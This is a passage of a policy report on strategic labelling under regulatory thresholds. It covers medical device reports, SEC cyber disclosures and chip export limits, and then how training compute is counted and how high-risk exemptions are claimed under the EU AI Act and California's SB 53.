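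The FDA disputes that all of these labels were wrong. Its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page explains that a report mentioning a death shouldn't go under "death" unless the filer believes the device was or may have been a factor. An FDA spokesperson added that many of the disputed reports involved Class III devices, the highest-risk class, which doctors often use in very ill patients. This is a fair objection. Lalani and colleagues counted reports in which the patient had died, but a patient with an implanted heart pump may die of something unrelated to the pump, so some of those labels were presumably correct. However, a filer who doesn't know the cause is supposed to choose "death" rather than a milder category.

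Manufacturers had a reason to choose the milder label. They filed more than 95% of the reports, according to MedTech Dive. Lalani and colleagues believe that the FDA routinely reviews every death report but not every report of an injury or malfunction. The FDA responded that it reviews them all. Madris Kinard, a co-author whose company makes the search software used in the study, told ICIJ that manufacturers face no fines. If both claims are right, a manufacturer that mislabels a death is unlikely to be corrected and faces little penalty.

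That doesn't prove that companies did this deliberately. The descriptions in the misfiled reports stated that the patient had died, which someone trying to hide a death would be unlikely to write. The wrong category might still hide the death if nobody reads the description. Reports are also misfiled in the other direction, as deaths. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined reports on devices that use AI and found only two in the "death" category, both about the same company's blood glucose monitor. In both, the description stated that the death was unrelated to the device. Two reports are too few to estimate a rate, but a company that chose labels to protect itself wouldn't have filed either of them as a death.

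Events that never reach the database may be a bigger problem than wrong categories. MedTech Dive reported that from 2002 to 2013, the manufacturer of Essure, a permanent birth control device, received complaints of adverse events from 32,000 women, while the FDA received 1,023 reports. Some of those complaints may not have met the legal test for a report, but the gap is very large. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a British Medical Journal study of about 4.4 million reports, which found that manufacturers also often file late.

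Mislabelling is easier to study in the device system than under California's AI law. A manufacturer that wrongly calls a death a malfunction may still have to file a report, and a researcher can read the description years later. Under California's law, an AI developer that wrongly decides that an event doesn't count as an incident files nothing, so researchers have no report to check.

### Cyberattacks and the word "material"

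In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring public companies to disclose "material" cybersecurity incidents, broadly those that would matter to investors. A company must report such an incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular financial reports, within four business days of deciding that it is material. Item 8.01 of the same form is for other events that a company chooses to announce.

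As under California's AI law, the company's own judgment helps determine when the deadline starts. The SEC rule limits this discretion by requiring companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". Announcing an incident voluntarily under Item 8.01 doesn't remove that duty.

In the rule's first months, some companies filed under Item 1.05, which is for material cybersecurity incidents, while stating that the incident was not material or that they hadn't decided yet, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Additional Guidance Relating to Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure*. A company worried about its share price might be expected to avoid that label. These companies may have assumed that news of a cyberattack belonged under the item with "cybersecurity" in its title. Their lawyers may also have preferred an unnecessary filing to an accusation of missing the deadline,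 which would be strategic labelling that leads to too much disclosure.

On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 to disclose cybersecurity incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality they had not yet determined. His statement, reprinted in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), encouraged companies to keep disclosing these incidents, but under Item 8.01, because investors might otherwise mistake minor incidents for material ones or material incidents for minor ones. If a company later decides that such an incident is material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. The statement has no legal force, though a company's lawyers would be unlikely to ignore it.

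Gerding also reminded companies that materiality isn't only about money. They should consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. An incident may be so significant that a company should call it material before it knows the effects. The advice is sensible, but it gives companies many factors and no formula for weighing them, so two honest companies could label similar attacks differently.

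The statement also makes filings after May 2024 harder to interpret. A company that uses Item 8.01 may be following Gerding's advice or avoiding the word "material", and the filing could look the same either way. A shift from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01 would therefore be poor evidence that companies had become less candid. Following each incident over time would give better evidence. If a company kept an attack under Item 8.01 for months and then reported heavy losses from it, investors could reasonably ask what it knew when it first filed. The voluntary filing makes that question possible because it is a dated public account of what the company chose to disclose.

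### Chips built to fit under the limit

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. One criterion was interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips with slower connections. Intel made a similar version of its Gaudi 2 chip. As Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* explains, the 2022 rule constrained supercomputers and other large installations but didn't limit the performance of the individual processors that Chinese companies could buy.

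CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was legal. The chips were below the limit, so nobody mislabelled anything. Nvidia's motive is unusually clear, since it designed the chips specifically for the Chinese market under the new rule. Whether to call this avoidance or compliance depends on the rule's purpose. Nvidia did what it was asked if the government wanted to slow the connections between chips. But the redesign defeated much of the purpose if the rule was meant to keep China from training advanced AI models, and BIS came to believe that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

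BIS announced a revision on 17 October 2023, just over a year after the first rule. The revision replaced the interconnect speed criterion with total performance and performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. Officials said the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS (2023) described two sets of changes, one to the chip criteria and one to prevent circumvention. The rule was due to take effect on 16 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to some of the company's chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

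The immediate restriction covered products with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres. The data-centre condition is partly a label, because it can depend on how Nvidia describes the product to customers.

Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) took the revision as a warning to chip designers that developing powerful chips for China would not be worthwhile, because the rules would be updated to cover them. AMD had been considering a Chinese version of its own chips, and Rhodium Group thought the revision had ended those plans. The warning may be weaker if regulators respond slowly. A redesign that costs $100 million and earns $20 million a month (again, illustrative figures) recovers its cost in five months, which leaves seven months of profit if the regulator takes a year to respond. These chip limits date from 2022 and 2023 and aren't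 a guide to current export rules.

### Changing the product, the count or the label

Nvidia changed its product openly. Anyone could compare the H800's specifications with the export rule, so the government could see the response and rewrite the limit. The French threshold was also a number, but many employers changed the count without changing the firm, and unions couldn't calculate a firm's legal size themselves. A numerical threshold is therefore hard to cheat only if someone besides the company can check the number, as a customer can by testing a chip's speed.

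Training compute is more like the French headcount than the speed of a chip, because a customer can't work out the total from the finished model and California's transparency reports don't have to include it. If developers do avoid the 10^26 threshold, the French evidence is a reason to check first how they counted their compute. Askenazy and colleagues could check French firms only because employers had filed a second set of records for another purpose. For AI, the closest equivalent might be a cloud provider's billing records.

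Labels that need judgment are harder to check than either kind of number. If companies shift doubtful deaths into "malfunction", attacks into "not material", or driver-assistance systems into a lower level of automation, the data won't show a peak just below a threshold, like the one at 49. Someone has to read the individual cases and defend their interpretation, as Lalani and colleagues had to when the FDA disputed their count.

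The device and cyberattack cases also show that a count of wrong labels is poor evidence of intent, because people misclassified events even when the mistake made their company look worse. The French study handled this best, because it measured how often firms got the number wrong where nothing was at stake, and then how much more often they understated it near the threshold. The extra 20 percentage points are much better evidence of strategy than the 70% total. A similar test for AI incidents would need both clear and doubtful cases, including events that developers decided not to report. It would then check whether mistakes favoured the developer more often when a duty depended on the label.

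## Training compute thresholds and how the total is counted

Developers calculate their own models' training compute, just as French firms calculate their own headcount. They estimate it from the model's design or from the chips used, and decide which parts of the development work to include. Either step can move a model across a legal threshold without any change to the model.

### Two ways to estimate the total

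The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for counting training compute, and let developers use another if it is accurate enough. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

For most large language models, the developer can work from the design:

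C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these P should be the number of active parameters.

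The developer can also work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieved.

Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and is trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The design formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The hardware formula gives about the same total for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 26 days at 40% utilisation. But if the developer assumed 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

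The European Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the actual figure. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to notify anyone yet. An official could not easily tell whether a figure in this range was estimated carefully or chosen to avoid notification.

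*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended requiring developers to report both estimates. A large gap between the two would suggest a mistake or a false figure. The final guidelines don't require both.

### What goes into the total

Suppose the developer in the example also used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data (training text written by AI models) and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

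However, the Commission leaves out compute spent on training a reward model, a separate model that does the scoring during reinforcement learning. If 6 × 10^23 of the extra compute was spent on training one, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^24 and the model is below the threshold again. So how a developer classifies its own work can determine whether the law applies, even though the threshold is a number.

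Under SB 53, the total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. The law doesn't give more detailed counting rules.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
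| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing and other evaluations | Left out | Not mentioned |

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, used to be the most obvious gap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that President Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just under 10^26 operations and then improved it with unlimited fine-tuning. The EU and California have closed this gap, at least where the same company does both the original training and the fine-tuning.

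The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Under that wording, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though its competitors could then use the data too.

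It is less clear how to count abandoned runs. The Commission excludes compute that helped only by teaching the developer's staff something, such as compute used in a failed experiment. A developer might train five versions of a model at 4 × 10^24 each and release the best. The total is 4 × 10^24 if the four rejected versions count as failed experiments, but 2 × 10^25 if they are treated like the 90 discarded samples. The guidelines don't cover this case, and a developer could argue for the lower figure in good faith.

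The largest exclusion is for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cited the Commission's draft guidelines as support for counting the compute used to train the teacher, but the final guidelines exclude that compute.

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model that it never releases. The teacher has 10^12 active parameters and generates 10^12 tokens for the student. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the student's total. The student has 10^11 active parameters, and training it on 10^13 tokens adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the 10^25 threshold, although it learned from a model trained with five times the threshold.

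The teacher may not trigger any EU duties either, because those duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, and lawyers could argue either way about whether a teacher meets that test. Under SB 53, a company that trained an unreleased teacher with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for a student below the threshold.

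Distillation is not suspicious in itself, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes it as increasingly standard at the leading labs. Meta, for example, used its large Llama 4 Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities using 3% of the compute.

### Updates, new models and modified models

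Developers now update their models often, so the total also depends on what counts as a new model. The European Commission defines a model by its large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives it its general abilities. It treats any changes the same developer makes after that run starts as part of the same model, whether they come before or after release and whatever name the developer sells it under.

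Compute therefore accumulates across updates. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then runs three rounds of reinforcement learning at 4 × 10^23 FLOP each, the third round brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or earlier if it learns in advance that it will.

This rule prevents a developer from restarting the count with each version, but it also gives some developers a reason to call a release an update. Companies with models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, and the Commission applies that later date throughout a model's life. A developer could therefore build a much stronger version on an old pre-training run and claim the 2027 deadline. The guidelines as written would allow this, and building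 on an existing run is often the cheapest option anyway.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides, so each company writes and applies its own test. Because the test is public, outsiders can complain if a company ignores it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed, would have set numerical thresholds, treating a fine-tuned covered model as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

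When a company modifies another company's model, the European Commission generally regards it as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

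The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute and the first company's own model is still below the threshold. On a literal reading, neither has to notify the Commission, although the Commission calls its rule only "indicative" and could look at the facts of the case.

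SB 53 seems to have a similar gap, because a company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. Two unrelated companies that each used 6 × 10^25 operations to train the same model would produce a frontier model without either becoming a frontier developer.

### Proposals for a stricter count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting compute and cost:

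1. Count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, including teacher models and data preparation.
2. Leave out existing resources that anyone can get for free, such as open models.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exclusion.
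6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The EU already follows some of these recommendations. It accepts estimates, and a developer that notifies the Commission must state its total and describe its method. On other points the EU is stricter. It counts the compute behind any existing model whose weights a developer builds on, even if that model was free. It also counts all training that changes the model's parameters, including training to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt refusal training because a developer close to a threshold might otherwise do less of it.

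Developers could exploit the exemptions in principles 2 and 3. A developer could publish a half-trained model and then leave it out of the count as a free resource, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer released in roughly the previous six months. It could also describe ordinary training as safety work. They address this with the itemised report, which is probably the most useful of the seven proposals for detecting strategic labelling. At present, a developer that stays below the threshold by excluding some of its compute doesn't have to report what it excluded. They acknowledge that detailed accounts would be a burden and could expose sensitive information.

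Pistillo and Villalobos take a different approach, which is to correct a model's total for techniques that get more capability out of the same compute. They studied the Biden order and the EU AI Act, and proposed four corrections:

- Fine-tuning would count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this figure because the average benefit became statistically detectable at 14.4%, where it was about 2%.
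- For distillation and other ways of reusing a trained model, regulators would allow for a compute saving of up to ten times. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25.
- For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a smaller trained model, they would allow for a saving of 20% to 76%.
- Regulators would consider inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers questions. Using 100 to 1,000 times more than the usual optimum can typically replace about a hundredfold increase in training.

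These corrections would bring the total closer to measuring capability, which is what regulators care about, but they would be hard to enforce. For example, an expanded model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 to train normally if expansion saved 20%, and 2.1 × 10^25 if it saved 76%. That range runs from well below the EU threshold to about twice the threshold, so the developer and the regulator could each choose a figure that suited them. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. The 15% rule would also add another threshold that developers could stay just below, which SB 53 avoids by counting all fine-tuning.

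Inference compute is even harder to count, because customers decide how long a model works on a problem after the developer has had to classify it. Counting the compute the developer actually used, as Casper and colleagues propose, looks more workable. But Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that technically comply but evade its purpose, so regulators would have to keep revising the definition.

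### Whether developers stay under the lines

Bunching would leave a cluster of models just below a threshold and a gap just above it. The best public data for checking this comes from Epoch AI, which searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and had found 33 by mid-2025. It listed another 22 that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't rule out that they were above it.

There is no sign of a gap above 10^25. Eight of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^25, including Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 and Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25. Other models are just below the threshold. Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 for Movie Gen, a video generator, but it also trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25, so it wasn't keeping all its models under the threshold.

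There is no visible cluster just below 10^26 either. The nearest estimate below that threshold is 6.4 × 10^25, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the nearest above it is 1.5 × 10^26, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

This is weak evidence of honesty, because the data is too rough to reveal anything but extreme bunching. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight of the models. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers almost the whole gap between the EU and American thresholds.

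A small change in an estimate can move a model across a compute threshold. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because it assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. That reasonable assumption raised the figure by 19%, and a researcher looking for bunching just below a threshold would need to measure differences of 10% or 20%.

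Epoch AI's list also ends too early, before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and before SB 53 took effect. Developers could see the EU rules coming, but a fair test needs models planned after the rules took effect. The only later evidence concerns the largest runs. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* shows that the record for estimated training compute was still growing exponentially up to August 2026. As the cost-benefit model predicts, the leading developers are evidently not holding their biggest models under 10^26. This is weak evidence about how companies behave when they approach a threshold for the first time.

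EU notifications could eventually provide better data. Developers have had to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk since August 2025. Article 52(6) of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* mentions information from providers and "technical compliance dialogues" in the first year, but it doesn't give the number of notifications or mention any developer that tried to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

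The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training data. Mondaq does not list compute totals among the subjects.

The right to rebut the presumption could reduce bunching. A developer just above 10^25 can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission says this standard will rise as models improve and it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the argument should be easier for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26. The extra duties apply in full until the Commission agrees, and the developer has to supply the evidence. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the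 Commission treats those as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. Some developers may still prefer making this argument to training a worse model.

A developer can also avoid the EU rules by keeping the model out of the EU, without changing its training. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that thresholds may make companies less willing to release models that the rules cover. A chart of compute totals wouldn't show this kind of avoidance.

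Even a clear cluster of models below a threshold could have causes other than developers avoiding the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that developers try to use less compute whatever the law says, because compute costs money. It cites a Cohere model that, about a year after the original GPT-4, outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. A threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, but outsiders can't tell whether they did so for that reason or to save money.

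Changes in how developers train models have a similar effect. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and Epoch AI believes that using the same amount for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. A developer that stopped pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations and moved on to reinforcement learning might simply be using the best available method.

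A researcher would need to see developers' plans as well as their results to separate avoidance from these explanations. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total before the main run starts. If an estimate fell from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 in the same week that a lawyer joined the discussion, that would be good evidence of strategy. A researcher could also use the method of the French headcount study to check whether developers leave out more items when their totals are close to a threshold than when they are far from it. Cost and technical fashion would not easily explain such a difference. Officials can't run that test now, because developers below the threshold don't have to file their compute accounts.

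To detect false totals, Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would identify candidates for investigation, but an efficient design or distillation from a good teacher model would produce the same pattern. They also propose checking totals against cloud providers' records and protecting whistleblowers, but concede that regulators may need new legal powers to get the records. If an EU developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer, and the duties apply from the day the model met the condition.

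### Compute as a first filter

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is practical. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes them as the first stage of a two-stage system, in which regulators use compute to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities and impose restrictions only if the tests find any. Testing every new model would be expensive, and start-ups would find it hardest to afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often aren't known until after release. Compute is roughly known before training starts, and a developer that can afford a very large run can probably afford the tests.

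Transformer also doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is plausible, but a developer can get below a threshold without lying, by choosing a low utilisation figure, leaving out a teacher model's compute or calling a rejected version an experiment.

Critics reply that compute is becoming a worse filter. According to Epoch AI, when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, and more compute reliably produced a better model. Distillation, reward models, reasoning training and the tools a model can use after release have weakened the link between compute and capability. A simple total counts an operation used for reasoning training the same as one used for pre-training, although the reasoning operation may add far more capability. Epoch AI still sees a role for compute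 in choosing which models to scrutinise, and expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most on compute.

Hyperdimensional argues that regulators have no good place to set the threshold. If they keep raising it to follow the largest models, it covers only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. The first half of this argument rests on the questionable assumption that the biggest companies would test just as carefully without a legal duty. The counts support the second half.

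In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81). The earlier projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 was the middle of three scenarios in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The other two gave about 10 and about 80. The "handful" that Mondaq reported for mid-2026 seems closer to the low scenario, but developers disclose so little that the true number could well be higher.

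Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the higher threshold would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027, as many as the lower one covered in April 2025, so raising it would delay growth in the number of covered models by less than two years. Developers can also reach a given level of capability with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

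A threshold that moved with the largest training run would keep the number of models it covers steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a developer planning a model would have to guess how much compute its competitors were about to use, which they rarely publish. A moving threshold would therefore make it hard to meet California's criterion that companies can tell before training whether the law will cover them.

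## Risk classes and exemptions that developers claim for themselves

Many duties in AI law depend on how a company describes its product rather than on a compute total. The description may cover what the product is for, how closely a person has to supervise it, or whether the release is final, and it often refers to the company's intentions.

### "Not high-risk" in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that developed it) must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. A provider whose system is close to this list can avoid these duties by arguing that the system's purpose isn't on the list, or by accepting that it is and claiming an exemption under Article 6(3).

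The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page applies it where the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task;
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
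3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
4. carry out a preparatory task for an assessment on the Annex III list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things about a person, such as performance at work, so a tool that scores job applicants will rarely qualify for the exemption. A tool that only copies details from CVs into a standard table might qualify, since the law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

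Law firms summarise the test differently. Freshfields says a provider can claim the exemption if it meets at least one of the four conditions, while Paul, Weiss, in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, says the system must also pose no significant risk. The difference could matter for a tool that does a narrow job where mistakes are serious, such as sorting asylum claims into queues, and a provider could choose the less strict reading in good faith.

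The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, and released a draft in May. The draft takes a narrow view of the exemption. A provider can't obtain it just by requiring a person to be involved, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A provider also can't split an AI agent into small steps and claim that each is merely procedural, because the Commission would judge the combined system. Freshfields notes that a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

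A provider can also argue that its system's purpose isn't on the high-risk list. The Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, so a provider could try to exclude hiring in its terms of service while knowing that many customers will use the product to rank applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an exclusion isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. A product presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A customer who turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool can also become its legal provider and take on the provider's duties.

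AI built into a regulated product is high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions such as convenience or performance optimisation don't count. But the definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. Paul, Weiss report that, under the draft guidelines, calling a component a "performance optimiser" doesn't take it outside the definition if its failure could realistically create a physical hazard.

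The guidelines won't be binding even when they are final. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation was to end on 23 July 2026, with a final version expected by the end of the year.

### What a provider has to put on record

A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and give it to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The recital quoted in *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025) describes the duty as a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. This reasoning holds only if the provider has classified its system correctly, which registration helps others check.

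The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected that without registration, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption unduly and avoid public scrutiny. Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty but shortened the form. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows that a provider must still enter its name, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions it relies on. The Omnibus deleted two items that appear in the original text in Statewatch's *Annex II*: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the member states where the system is available.

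The summary was probably the more useful of the two for outsiders. A journalist will be able to see that a recruitment product relies on the "preparatory task" condition, but not why the provider thinks it qualifies. Even so, researchers could count how often providers rely on each condition and compare the registered purpose with the provider's advertising.

The database will miss providers that think their product's purpose isn't on the Annex III list, because the duties to document and register apply only to listed systems. A company that wanted to avoid attention would do better to call its recruitment tool a "productivity assistant" than to admit what it is and claim the exemption. An official can learn very little from an empty search result, because an honest company with a real productivity assistant would also file nothing.

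### What happens if the label is wrong

According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, national market surveillance authorities evaluate a system when they have sufficient reason to doubt the provider's claim to the exemption. If the system turns out to be high-risk, the provider must comply within a set period or face a fine. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements also faces a fine.

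Article 80 is unusual in making motive part of the legal test. This is fair to a provider that made an honest mistake, but it weakens the incentive to be careful in doubtful cases. Suppose that complying costs €300,000, there is a 10% chance that an authority reviews the label, and a review always finds the system to be high-risk. Suppose also that a reviewing authority has a 5% chance of proving a deliberate breach and imposing a €15 million fine. A provider that claims the exemption then expects to pay €30,000 for complying late and €75,000 in fines, or €105,000 in total, compared with €300,000 for complying from the start. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a large maximum fine can deter much less when an authority has to prove intent. The written assessment could make intent easier to prove, since it is a dated record of what the provider thought.

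This procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page, but authorities have little to review yet. The Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were missing and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards had come out by October 2026.

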